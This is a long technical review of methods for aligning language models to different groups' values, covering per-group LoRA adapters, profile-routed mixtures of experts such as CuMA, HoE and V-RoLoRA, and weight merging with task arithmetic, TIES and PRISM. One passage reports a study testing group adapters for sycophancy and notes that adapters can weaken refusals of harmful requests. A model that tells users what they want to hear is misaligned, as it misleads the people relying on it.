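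Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, train a single model without separate comments, rewarding it for listing distinct perspectives that match a reference set. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat the modular system by 19.1 percent in relative terms. It had an advantage because it was trained on the kind of data used in the test and the community models were not. Still, one small model can learn to present several opposed views when training rewards it for including all of them.

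### Adapters trained apart don't combine into new abilities

Some questions require two adapters at once. In *Position*, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied this with facts instead of values. They trained one adapter on the fact that Zint's spouse is Frosk and another on the fact that Frosk lives in Narik, then tested whether a model using both could answer where Zint's spouse lives.

Their theory uses a one-layer model. Let $\phi$ be the list of numbers that represents the prompt "Zint's spouse" just before the output weights. The simplest rank-one update that changes the answer is

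$$\Delta W = \frac{(e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\,\phi^{\top}}{\|\phi\|^2}$$

where $e_{\text{new}}$ and $e_{\text{old}}$ mark the new and old answers. On another prompt, represented by $\phi'$, the update pushes towards the new answer in proportion to the overlap $\phi\cdot\phi'$. The question about where Zint's spouse lives overlaps with the training prompts of both adapters, so their sum pushes towards a mixture of Frosk and Narik. The question also never mentions Frosk. If the second adapter stores many people's homes, nothing in the prompt picks out the right one.

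Larger models failed in the same way. Chen and colleagues trained two adapters on false facts about real people and places for each of six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. With both adapters combined, accuracy was 1 to 9 percent, even when the models were prompted to reason step by step. Accuracy rose to between 74 and 95 percent when they added worked two-step examples about invented people to both adapters' training data. Adding the examples to only one adapter's data gave 9 to 35 percent.

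By analogy, an honesty adapter and an autonomy adapter might each answer well on their own but fail to weigh the two values together. Helping the sibling tell the parents satisfies both values, but neither adapter needs to learn that answer to do well on its own data. If values behave like facts in this respect, developers would have to train both adapters on some examples that weigh one value against the other, so the training would no longer be fully separate.

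### Norms that every adapter should share

Separate training also does nothing to keep the adapters in agreement on norms that all the groups accept. Suppose ten groups all condemn forging a parent's signature, and each adapter independently has a 5 percent chance of getting this wrong. The chance that all ten get it right is only about 60 percent. A joint adapter could learn the norm from all ten groups' examples.

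Kim and Lee found that their adapters' output probabilities moved steadily further apart during training. Some of that is the intended specialisation, so testing whether the adapters have lost shared norms requires questions on which the groups agree. In a related design, *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) trains one adapter per group. It uses factual questions and stories about personal conduct to test each adapter for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

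Safety is the most important shared norm, and freezing the base model doesn't protect it while an adapter is active. Bhandari and colleagues found that an adapter trained only on helpfulness lowered the harmlessness margin with one dataset and raised it with another.

Kim and Lee did not train for harmlessness, and their results on it are also mixed. A plain average of their four adapters raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.4 to 48.3 percent on one harmlessness test but lowered it from 50.4 to 45.9 percent on another. These figures are for the combined adapters, so a single adapter could still be unsafe. Lee and colleagues found no increase in social stereotypes after training their cultural adapters, but a model that avoids stereotypes may still comply with dangerous requests.

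A developer can check for this damage by comparing each adapter's refusal rate with the base model's on the same harmful requests. Adding safety examples to each adapter's training data should reduce the damage, but the developer then has to teach the same norm separately to every adapter.

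## Mixtures of experts that route by question and by person

A mixture of LoRA experts has several adapters and a router that picks which of them process each input. Training determines what the groups share, whereas a developer who trains one adapter per group has to decide that in advance. For example, the router could send everyone's arithmetic questions to the same adapters but send moral questions to different adapters depending on the user's group.

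### From router scores to an answer

Each token reaches a layer as a list of numbers $h$, its hidden state, which reflects the token and the text before it. The layer then takes four steps:

1. The router gives each of the $N$ experts a score. In the simplest case, the scores are $s = W_r h$.
2. It keeps the $k$ highest scores and drops the rest.
3. A softmax turns the remaining scores into weights $g_i$ that add up to 1.
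4. The layer adds the weighted outputs of the chosen experts to the output of the frozen weights:

$$h' = W_0h + \sum_i g_i B_iA_ih$$

*SAMoRA* (2026) gives essentially this sum as the general form of such a layer. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k = 2$, the first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two contribute nothing to the output, so this token doesn't train them. So if two groups' tokens never reach the same expert, training on one group can't damage the other's experts, as with adapters chosen by hand. But the groups still share the router, so training on one can change which experts the other's tokens reach.

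A router tends to favour a few experts, because the ones it picks early get more training and become more useful. Developers counter this with a load-balancing penalty, $N\sum_i f_iP_i$, where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of selections that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the router's average probability for it. With eight experts, the penalty is 1 if the router uses them all equally and 4 if it uses only two, in equal shares.

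Using all experts equally works poorly when groups differ in size. Equal use would give each of the eight experts 12.5 percent of the selections, so a group that supplies 5 percent of the data can't fill one expert, and the load-balancing penalty pushes the router to mix that group with others. *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) also notes that load balancing discourages experts from specialising.

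### CuMA: a router that reads the user's profile

In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues add the user's profile to the router's input:

$$s = W_r\,[h \oplus e_d]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ means joining two lists end to end. To get $e_d$, the researchers write the profile as a phrase, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand", and turn it into numbers with a frozen embedding model. The system has eight experts and uses two for each token.

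In this formula, a profile changes an expert's score by the same amount for every question. An appendix describes a two-layer router that can instead make the profile's effect depend on the question.

The main test is WorldValuesBench, built from the World Values Survey. The model receives a person's profile and predicts their answer to a multiple-choice question. Sun and colleagues sampled 500,000 such items from a dataset covering 65 countries. Besides accuracy, they measured how far probability would have to move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the human one. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

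| Method | Trained weights (share of base model) | Accuracy | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 31.68% | 0.385 |
| Base model with a persona prompt | 0% | 34.92% | 0.286 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.37% | 40.06% | 0.270 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 45.54% | 0.223 |
| MixLoRA | 3.01% | 43.50% | 0.290 |
| HydraLoRA | 2.31% | 45.36% | 0.279 |
| CuMA, rank 8 | 1.53% | 49.02% | 0.198 |
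| CuMA, rank 64 | 4.15% | 50.64% | 0.188 |

MixLoRA and HydraLoRA are mixtures whose routers read only the hidden state. On Llama-3.1-8B, CuMA reached 50.46 percent and full fine-tuning 45.25 percent.

CuMA's advantage grew on profiles held out of training. Its accuracy fell from 50.64 to 48.10 percent, while HydraLoRA's fell from 45.36 to 36.24 percent and LoRA's from 40.06 to 32.40 percent. CuMA's losses were similar across nine cultural regions, ranging from 1.7 points in English-speaking countries to 2.4 in African-Islamic ones. The held-out profiles were new combinations of attributes such as age, gender and education within countries the model had already seen, so the test doesn't show that CuMA can handle an unfamiliar culture.

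CuMA also led on open-ended answers. After reinforcement learning, a GPT-4o judge preferred its answers to the base model's in 78.2 percent of comparisons on one dataset and 76.8 percent on another. HydraLoRA's figures were 73.6 and 70.4 percent. GPT-4o also supplied the training reward, so these rates may partly measure how well each model learned to produce answers that GPT-4o rates highly.

### The mean-collapse theorem

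Sun and colleagues blame the weaker results of ordinary fine-tuning on mean collapse, and offer a theorem to explain it. Suppose two groups have shares $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of the data, and their answers cluster around $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. If a model can represent only a single bell curve, the curve that best fits the pooled answers has its centre at

$$\mu^* = \pi_1\mu_1 + \pi_2\mu_2$$

If the groups are equally large and $\delta$ standard deviations apart, an answer at this midpoint is about $2e^{-\delta^2/8}$ times as likely as an answer at either group's centre. For $\delta = 6$, the ratio is about 2 percent, so the model centres on an answer that hardly anyone gives.

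The mathematics is right for a bell curve, but a language model can represent other distributions. Suppose half the respondents choose 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half choose 10. The best-fitting bell curve is centred at 5.5. A language model gives each option its own probability, so it can put 50 percent on 1 and 50 percent on 10. This gives the lowest loss possible without information about which group a respondent belongs to, and it doesn't require experts.

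The theorem also gives the two models different information. The single curve ignores the profile $d$, while the mixture's router identifies each person's group perfectly. A single curve that used the profile could fit both groups too. If $d$ is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, the curve could be centred on $5.5 + 4.5d$. The theorem therefore supports giving the model information about who is asking, which a shared model can also use.

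The paper's condition for groups to count as separate is also very strict. The squared distance between their centres must far exceed the number of dimensions in the model's hidden state. Both base models have 4,096 dimensions, so the centres would have to be much more than 64 standard deviations apart. Sun and colleagues don't report this distance for any real groups.

The paper's evidence for collapse is that predictions from the models using LoRA and its variant DoRA had an entropy of about 1.38, compared with 1.17 for CuMA. If the unit is nats, these values are equivalent to choosing among 4.0 and 3.2 equally likely answers, respectively. But entropy is also high when a model splits its probability between opposite ends of the scale or has learned little from the profiles. A more direct test would check whether the models put extra probability on the middle options when the groups choose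 the ends.

The paper attributes the collapse to interfering gradients but reports no gradient measurements. Its closest evidence is how often different demographic groups used the same experts for the same question. The overlap was 76.4 percent on school mathematics and 18.2 percent on WorldValuesBench. If each group were assigned two of eight experts at random, the overlap would average 25 percent, or 18 percent if it is measured as a share of all the experts either group uses. The router separates the groups more on questions about values than on mathematics, but only about as much as random assignment would.

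### Information about the person, or separate weights?

The WorldValuesBench prompt already begins with the person's profile, so CuMA receives the profile twice, once as text and once through the router. Sun and colleagues removed each of these in turn:

| Profile in the prompt | Profile in the router | Accuracy | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50.64% | 0.188 |
| Yes | No | 47.08% | 0.197 |
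| No | Yes | 44.26% | 0.306 |
| No | No | 32.15% | 0.352 |

The last row also removes the routing, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Still, either source of information raises accuracy by 12 to 15 points, while adding the profile to the router when the prompt already includes it raises accuracy by 3.6 points.

Those 3.6 points make up most of CuMA's 5.1-point lead over full fine-tuning. Both versions have eight experts and differ in whether the router gets a clean summary of the profile at every layer, so this result doesn't show that separate weights are necessary. The missing comparison is with a single adapter that receives the same summary, for instance as an extra input to each layer.

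The paper doesn't state separately whether the prompts for the dense baselines, the models without experts, included the profile. They probably did, since full fine-tuning scored 13 points higher than the version of CuMA with no profile. In that case, the baselines were shared models conditioned on the profile, and the theorem about a model that ignores the profile doesn't apply to them. If the prompts didn't include the profile, the comparison with CuMA mostly measures the benefit of having it.

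Another experiment, which uses soft routing, comes closer to isolating the effect of separation. Every token uses all eight experts in varying proportions, so every group trains every expert. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points, to 48.08 percent, and the distance rose to 0.227. Sun and colleagues conclude that strict separation is essential. But soft routing, which they describe as effectively a dense model, still had higher accuracy than every baseline in the main comparison.

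In the ablations, load balancing seems to contribute more than routing by person to CuMA's better match to the human distribution. The researchers suggest that routers without the profile produce stereotyped answers, which would explain why HydraLoRA is fairly accurate but has a distance of 0.279. But removing the profile from CuMA's router raised the distance by only 0.009. Removing the load-balancing penalty as well raised it by another 0.069, to 0.266, close to HydraLoRA's figure.

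A router that reads only hidden states can still route by person, because those states carry information from the prompt. Islam and colleagues studied this in three language models that use mixtures of experts throughout. They trained the models on questions with system messages describing the preferred style, background knowledge, level of detail and harmlessness. They then looked for internal features that appeared during training, and for the experts that processed the tokens where each feature was active.

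In Qwen3-30B-A3B, different features mostly mapped to different experts. One feature tracked the audience's level of expertise, and 52 percent of the tokens that activated it went to a single expert. When the researchers raised the scores of the linked experts in the original model, its output moved closer to the personalised model's than when they raised the scores of random experts. Ordinary routers can therefore respond to a preference without a separate profile input.

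But 82 percent of the Qwen model's new features were active mainly on the system message. An expert that processes words such as "advanced" there isn't necessarily the one that generates the answer for an advanced reader. Most of the features also concerned things like background knowledge and style, where people's preferences differ without the moral conflict in the sibling story.

### Parameters and tuning

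CuMA trains about 11 times as many weights as the LoRA baseline, but the extra adapter weights don't explain its lead. In the rank-8 version, the eight experts together have as many weights as one rank-64 adapter. The router accounts for the rest of the 1.53 percent. That version beat LoRA by 9 points. Full fine-tuning, which changed every weight in the model, also did worse than CuMA.

Tuning is a more serious concern. Sun and colleagues list one learning rate for each base model and don't describe searching for the best rate for each method. On Llama, the LoRA model scored 34.30 percent, below the 37.06 percent that Llama scored with a persona prompt and no fine-tuning. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of survey answers should outperform a prompted one, so the LoRA baseline was probably undertrained.

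The problem is common in research on adapters. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, found that 46 of 64 papers on LoRA variants used a fixed learning rate. They compared LoRA with nine variants on mathematics, coding, commonsense reasoning and instruction-following, tuning the learning rate for each method. The best rates differed by up to a factor of ten, but at those rates all the methods performed within 1 to 2 percent of one another. The nine variants included DoRA, which beat LoRA by 2.7 points in the Qwen results from *CuMA*.

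*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026), based on more than 3,000 experiments, likewise concludes that well-configured LoRA can match or beat most variants. Lee and colleagues' result makes an untuned LoRA model a weak baseline for claims about separate weights. But they didn't test mixtures of experts, so their result doesn't show that tuning would close CuMA's 10.6-point lead over LoRA.

Mixtures also have more settings to tune. *Adaptive Capacity Allocation for Vision Language Action Fine-tuning* (2026), a study of robot control, notes that the number of experts and the rank of each usually must be tuned separately for each dataset. If a developer tunes these but leaves the single adapter at its default settings, the comparison favours the mixture.

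When whole models are compared, differences in how they were trained may also explain the results. Islam and colleagues report that mixture-of-experts models personalised better than dense models with a similar number of active weights, but they acknowledge that the models also differed in their pre-training data and methods.

One set of baseline figures in *CuMA* needs checking too. On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, LoRA's accuracy is 38.53 percent for both Llama and Qwen, and DoRA's is 39.20 percent for both. Separately trained models would be unlikely to match to two decimal places. The preprint called CuMA's performance state-of-the-art, but the abstract of the version published in July 2026 calls it "competitive".

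### HoE: routing by the weight on each value

A profile is only indirect evidence of what someone values. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts*, let users set the weights on the objectives themselves. Their system, HoE, works in four stages:

1. Take models already fine-tuned for single objectives, and compress each one's changes from the base model into a LoRA adapter.
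2. Merge some of these changes to make extra adapters for particular mixtures of objectives.
3. Freeze all the adapters. For each of a few chosen weightings, train a small router that decides how much each adapter contributes to each token.
4. When a user requests a weighting, blend the routers trained for the nearest ones.

If a user wants 60 percent helpfulness and 40 percent harmlessness, and the nearest routers are for 100/0 and 50/50, the system gives them weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The adapters are frozen, so training the routers can't damage them, but the system still has to combine the adapters' outputs into one answer.

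With five objectives weighted equally on the HelpSteer dataset, HoE averaged 62.1, while Rewards-in-Context, a shared model that takes the desired scores in its prompt, averaged 61.1. HoE also had the better trade-off curve on five of seven pairs of objectives. One exception was the pair of helpfulness and harmlessness, where Rewards-in-Context did slightly better at some weightings.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also caused HoE trouble on prompts from HelpSteer2, which none of the methods had trained on. These are average reward scores for Llama-3.1-8B, including results for PAD, a method that adjusts the model's word probabilities as it writes:

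| Requested objectives | Base model | Rewards-in-Context | PAD | HoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 2.36 |
| Harmlessness | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.05 | 1.50 |
| Humour | −0.51 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.96 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Harmlessness and humour | −0.04 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 1.58 |
| Humour and helpfulness | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 1.63 |

HoE scored highest on each objective alone and on both mixtures that included humour. But on helpfulness and harmlessness together, it barely improved on the base model and scored lowest of the eight methods tested. Since the other methods did better, much of HoE's shortfall was avoidable. Its adapters had learned each objective well separately, but its routers combined them poorly for this pair.

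The routers contributed less than the adapters. On another set of unseen prompts, four adapters without a trained router scored 1.01 for helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.70 for harmlessness and humour, and 1.69 for humour and helpfulness. Adding three routers raised these scores to 1.05, 1.86 and 1.91.

HoE trains quickly if suitable single-objective models already exist. Training its routers for three objectives took about 6 hours on four GPUs. Training the three single-objective models as well adds 126 hours, for a total of about 132, compared with about 91 for Rewards-in-Context. HoE took 1.23 times as long as the base model to generate answers.

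### V-RoLoRA: routing by a list of values

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *V-RoLoRA*, route by a list $v$ of zeros and ones that states which values an answer should express. One dataset, Touché23-ValueEval, uses ten values, such as security and tradition. The other, the Moral Integrity Corpus, uses six moral foundations, such as care and loyalty. The weights on the experts are

$$g(v) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_gEv + b)$$

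where $E$ is a fixed random matrix and the system learns $W_g$ and $b$. The question itself has no effect on the routing. There is no top-$k$ step either, so every expert has some weight for every combination of values. The experts can specialise, but the design doesn't isolate them, and for any fixed $v$ they add up to one combined adapter.

Wang and colleagues trained the system on example answers, then with reinforcement learning. A small classifier predicted which values each answer expressed, and the reward was higher when its predictions matched $v$. The researchers used the same classifier for the final evaluation. The table gives micro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many of the requested values the answers express with how few others they add:

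| Method | Values, Qwen3-8B | Morals, Qwen3-8B | Values, Llama-3.1-8B | Morals, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter with the values in the prompt, examples only | 0.472 | 0.437 | 0.478 | 0.436 |
| Mixture of experts, examples only | 0.503 | 0.423 | 0.504 | 0.419 |
| One adapter, with reinforcement learning | 0.523 | 0.444 | 0.524 | 0.443 |
| V-RoLoRA, with reinforcement learning | 0.548 | 0.445 | 0.529 | 0.481 |

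In the paper's main comparison, only V-RoLoRA is trained with reinforcement learning, which raised the mixture's score by 0.022 to 0.062. When both systems were trained with reinforcement learning, using a mixture instead of one adapter added 0.000 to 0.038, so the training method accounts for more of the gain than the experts do. When Wang and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the other methods, all of them improved, and the single adapter with the values in its prompt improved most.

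The higher scores came with worse performance on rare values. Macro-F1 averages the scores for each value, so rare values count as much as common ones. For Llama on the ten values, reinforcement learning lowered the mixture's macro-F1 from 0.439 to 0.334 while raising its micro-F1. Macro-F1 also fell for both base models on the moral foundations. The classifier mostly assigned the answers a few common combinations of values, whatever the prompt requested. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier, which had been trained on few examples of the rare combinations and so rewarded the common ones too readily.

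Separate experts didn't help with new combinations of values either. When the researchers held out the rarest 10 percent of combinations, stating the values in the prompt gave an average overlap of 0.375 between the requested and expressed values, compared with 0.327 for V-RoLoRA. On the moral foundations, the figures were 0.343 and 0.307. A prompt describes each value in words the base model has already learned, while the router has to learn what each position in the list means.

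### When the routing goes wrong

A wrong profile can send someone to experts trained for another group. Suppose two groups give opposite answers to the sibling question, and a model trained on correct profiles gives each group's answer 95 percent probability. If 20 percent of profiles are wrong in use, the model's average loss is 0.64, not much better than the 0.69 it would get by ignoring the profile and giving each answer 50 percent. A model trained to account for this error rate would give the answer matching the profile 80 percent and have a loss of 0.50. The same calculation applies to a shared model with the profile in its prompt, so separate experts offer no protection against wrong profiles.

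Missing profiles are also a problem, since CuMA's accuracy without any profile was 32.15 percent, about the same as the base model's. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that real profiles may be incomplete, inaccurate or unavailable, but they don't report tests with wrong ones. Developers could train the router on some examples with attributes removed or marked as unknown, so that it learns a reasonable default.

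Even a correct profile can lead to stereotyping. With a profile covering age, gender, country, education, religion and more, CuMA still predicted the wrong answer for about half the survey items. Someone's country and religion don't determine whether they put honesty above autonomy. HoE and V-RoLoRA avoid guessing values from demographics by routing on stated values instead.

The human evaluation of CuMA's open-ended answers might not catch stereotypes. Five experts compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred CuMA's to the base model's 74 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for HydraLoRA's. But Sun and colleagues told the experts to judge how well each answer reflected the culture's values as measured by the World Values Survey, so they could still prefer a stereotyped answer.

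Finally, experts may not specialise at all, or may specialise in something other than values. CuMA's router grouped countries into recognisable cultural regions, and Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that it learned how values differ. But the frozen embedding model probably gave similar embeddings to countries with similar religions and locations, so the router may have inherited much of this pattern. Comparing the router's map of countries with one made from the embeddings alone would show how much the router learned.

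Specialisation isn't always useful, either. *From Isolation to Alignment* compared two adapters that each had a router and several output parts against a version that had no router and added the parts together. The parts in that version became nearly identical, with a typical cosine similarity above 0.85. But it averaged 75.5 percent on five ordinary language tasks, compared with 74.0 for HydraLoRA and 74.7 for a method designed to keep the parts different. In further tests, most of the benefit came from dropout, a standard protection against overfitting. A mixture can therefore outperform a single adapter even if its experts have all learned much the same thing.

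## What happens when separately trained weights are merged

A mixture of experts keeps separately trained weights apart and needs a router to choose among them. Merging adds the weights together, so the merged model has no router and is no bigger than the base model. The best evidence on how merging fails comes from skills such as mathematics and coding, not values. Skills rarely require opposite answers to the same question, so conflicting objectives can't explain a drop in performance after merging.

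### Task arithmetic

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) gives the recipe that later methods adapt. Add the task vectors $\tau_i$, the weight changes from fine-tuning on each task, to the base weights $\theta_0$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda\sum_i \tau_i$$

Developers choose the scale $\lambda$ by testing several values on held-out data. With a single task vector and $\lambda = 1$, the result is the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ makes the model worse at the task.

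Suppose task A requires weight $x$ to move from 0 to 1 and does not depend on $y$, while task B requires $y$ to move from 0 to 1 and does not depend on $x$. At $\lambda = 1$ the merged weights are $(1, 1)$, which suits both tasks. Averaging the two vectors ($\lambda = 1/2$) gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, which is half the change each task requires, and raising $\lambda$ to 1 restores the rest. If task B instead required $x$ to move to −1, the two changes would cancel at every $\lambda$, so raising it would not restore either one.

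Merging is equivalent to joint training at first. *Model Merging* proves that after one gradient step on a task's full dataset, the task vector is the negative gradient times the learning rate. Adding these vectors is therefore the same as taking one joint step, and opposed task vectors at this stage are gradient conflict. With more steps, the results diverge by an amount that depends on the curvature of the losses, because joint training recomputes every task's gradient at the shared weights, while each separately trained model uses only its own task's gradient at its own weights.

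### Why averaged weights can work at all

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a network that performs far worse than either. The two can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so averaging mixes neurons that have different roles. Fine-tuned copies of one base model keep its neuron order, so averaging them avoids this mismatch.

Such copies often have *linear mode connectivity*, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, state the condition for two sets of weights as

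$$\mathcal{L}\big((1-\alpha)\theta_1 + \alpha\theta_2\big) \le \max\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_1), \mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\big) + \varepsilon$$

for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and some small $\varepsilon$. *Model Merging* describes how Frankle and colleagues found out when this property appears. They trained two copies of an image network from the same point, feeding them the data in different random orders, and measured the loss along the line between the results. If the copies separated after a short period of shared training, the loss no longer rose in the middle.

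Song and Zheng also show that the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean loss of the two originals by at most $\tfrac{C}{8}\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|^2$, where $C$ is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Doubling the distance between the models quadruples this bound.

These results concern a single loss, but merging a mathematics model with a coding model involves two. The merged model may be at least as good at mathematics as the two originals are on average, yet still be far worse than the mathematics model. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) identify a stronger property, *weight disentanglement*, in which each task vector changes the model's behaviour only on inputs from its own task. They found that this property is the crucial factor in whether task arithmetic works for vision-language models, and that fine-tuning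 a linear approximation of the model strengthens it.

### TIES-Merging and the sign-conflict account

The classic explanation of failed merges comes from Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*. They blamed redundant changes and sign conflicts, and their method tackles both in three steps:

1. **Trim.** Keep the largest 20 percent of changes in each task vector and set the rest to zero.
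2. **Elect a sign.** At each weight, add up the surviving changes. The sign of the total wins.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the winning sign, ignoring the zeros.

Suppose three models change the same weight by +0.05, −0.03 and +0.001. The plain average is +0.007. If trimming removes the smallest change, the other two add up to +0.02, so TIES chooses the positive sign, discards the −0.03 and keeps the full +0.05.

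These are average scores when Yadav and colleagues tuned the scale on held-out data, except for the plain average, which has no scale to tune:

| Method | T5-large, seven language tasks | ViT-L/14, eight image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 88.8 | 94.2 |
| One jointly trained model | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 59.6 | 79.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 73.3 | 84.5 |
| TIES | 76.9 | 86.0 |

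The jointly trained models score within a point of the separate ones, so a single set of weights can handle all the tasks. Merging the separate models with TIES still loses 8 to 12 points. Most of that loss therefore comes from combining the weights after training, and joint training avoids it.

The signs of the weight changes clearly matter. When Yadav and colleagues flipped the signs of the largest changes, performance collapsed, but flipping the smallest 80 percent made little difference. They also tested small adapters for eleven tasks, replacing the elected signs with those of a jointly trained model. The score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the joint model's 73.1. But those signs came from a model trained on all the data, so they supplied information that merging normally lacks.

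The size of the changes seems to matter more than the sign election. Leaving out the election lowered scores by only 1.1 to 1.4 points in two settings, while fixing the scale at 1 lowered them by 2.5 and 5.2. Signs also conflicted between models fine-tuned on the same task, so a sign conflict needn't mean that two tasks require different changes. TIES is still a common baseline, but newer tests on larger language models contradict its account of interference.

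### Variance as a warning of collapse

Some merged language models do much worse than the base model they all started from. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse*, their October 2026 study, Lee and colleagues tried to predict these failures from the weights alone. Their measure of interference, the variance of the $K$ specialists' task vectors at each weight, is the mean squared change minus the square of the average change:

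$$I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \tau_k^2 - \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \tau_k\Big)^2$$

The table works through four cases with two specialists, giving the squared quantities in units of 0.0001:

| Change in model A | Change in model B | Average | Mean square | Square of average | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| +0.02 | 0 | +0.01 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
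| +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.04 | 20 | 16 | 4 |

The changes cancel completely in the first row. The second row shows dispersion, where merging only dilutes model A's change. The last row has as much interference as the first, even though both models moved the weight in the same direction, because variance also includes differences in how far they moved it.

To turn this into a warning, Lee and colleagues assume that each task vector is a shared signal plus independent noise. Averaging $K$ vectors divides the noise by $\sqrt K$, so a merge that multiplies the average by $c$ adds noise of about

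$$c\sqrt{\bar I / K}$$

where $\bar I$ is the average interference across the merged weights. They shorten every task vector to the length of the shortest one, average them, and by default multiply the average by a further $1/K$. A merge of two specialists therefore adds only a quarter of the sum of their shortened task vectors.

They evaluated 22 merges from four model families, with two to eight specialists each, on six tests of mathematics, knowledge and common sense. Seven merges were destructive, meaning that the average test result fell more than 10 points below the base model's or the model became very bad at predicting ordinary text. The other fifteen stayed within a point of the base model or beat it. The score flagged five of the seven destructive merges and none of the harmless ones.

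Lee and colleagues set the threshold using the first nine merges, then predicted the outcomes of fourteen more before evaluating them. Twelve predictions were correct. Nine of the fourteen merges were harmless, so predicting "harmless" every time would have been correct nine times.

Both errors were collapses that the score missed, one from merging a mathematics model with a finance model and the other from merging a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version. In the second merge, the average fell from 68.1 to 39.3. The two coding models had changed from the base model in almost the same way, so there was hardly any disagreement to measure. Merging them was roughly equivalent to moving the base halfway towards the coding model, and that alone caused the collapse. The researchers merged only the feed-forward layers and left the attention layers at their base values, so the mismatch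 between changed and unchanged layers may have contributed.

### Size predicts collapse better than disagreement

Harmless merges tended to have more sign conflict than destructive ones. Cancellation made up 72 percent of the interference in a harmless merge of eight specialists, but never more than 35 percent in the destructive merges. When a destructive merge and a harmless merge are picked at random, the destructive one has the higher cancellation share only a quarter of the time.

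A count of sign conflicts ignores how large the changes are. Two tiny random task vectors disagree in sign at half of all weights, yet merging them does no harm. In the merge that Lee and colleagues studied most closely, the mathematics and coding models disagreed at only 42 percent of weights, but their changes were large and the merge collapsed.

The overall size of the changes predicted collapse even better than their variance did. When Lee and colleagues replaced the variance in their score with the total mean square, the score separated the destructive outcomes from the harmless ones in all 22 cases, and the smallest destructive value was 21 times the largest harmless one. Using the average change that the merge adds worked equally well. The variance probably predicts collapse mainly because large task vectors usually have a large variance. The exception is the two coding models, whose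 changes were large but nearly identical, and the variance failed as a predictor there.

The sample of 22 merges is also narrower than it looks, because four of the five flagged merges contain a version of the same coding model. Lee and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the merged model averaged 55.4, close to the base model's 56.1. They then trained both copies on about another billion tokens at five times the learning rate. Each specialist became better at predicting text in its own field, but the merged model's average fell to 35.8. The score had crossed the threshold, and Lee and colleagues had predicted that the merged model would collapse.

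### PRISM: a repair that mostly returns to the base

The repair, PRISM, averages the task vectors first and then shrinks the result. In each layer it computes a threshold,

$$t = \sqrt{2\,\bar I\,\ln n}$$

where $\bar I$ is now the layer's average interference and $n$ is its number of merged weights. PRISM sets averaged changes smaller than $t$ to zero and moves the others towards zero by $t$. With a threshold of 0.03, a change of 0.01 disappears and a change of 0.05 becomes 0.02. A floor keeps at least 0.1 percent of the changes in each weight matrix. If cancellation makes up less than a tenth of the interference, PRISM leaves the average alone, which is why it didn't help in the two collapses that the score missed.

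These are the results for the mathematics and coding merge on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Model | Six-task average | Hard mathematics (MATH-500) | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.0 | 38.2 | 56.7 |
| Mathematics specialist | 61.5 | 53.6 | 34.1 |
| Coding specialist | 64.8 | 41.4 | 59.8 |
| Plain average | 49.5 | 5.8 | 13.4 |
| TIES | 61.1 | 24.6 | 17.7 |
| PRISM | 67.8 | 30.2 | 51.2 |

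PRISM avoids the collapse but does not give the merged model the specialists' skills. It raises the six-task average from 49.5 to 67.8, about the same as the base model's 68.0. The repaired model is also worse than the base at hard mathematics and coding, and far worse at mathematics than the specialist used in the merge.

The small size of PRISM's update explains much of this. The update is only 2.2 percent as long as the plain average, so the repaired model is very close to the base model. Lee and colleagues also shrank the plain average to the same length by multiplying every change by the same small number. The resulting model scored 68.1, so most of the repair needs no information about interference. In this merge, the 0.1 percent floor also overrode the threshold in every layer and determined which changes were kept.

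PRISM's choice of weights may still have some value. Under a different coding test set-up, PRISM solved 65.9 percent of the 164 HumanEval problems, compared with 62.8 percent for the base and 62.2 percent for the uniformly shrunken average. But its lead over the base is only about five problems.

### An audit of interference inside the merged model

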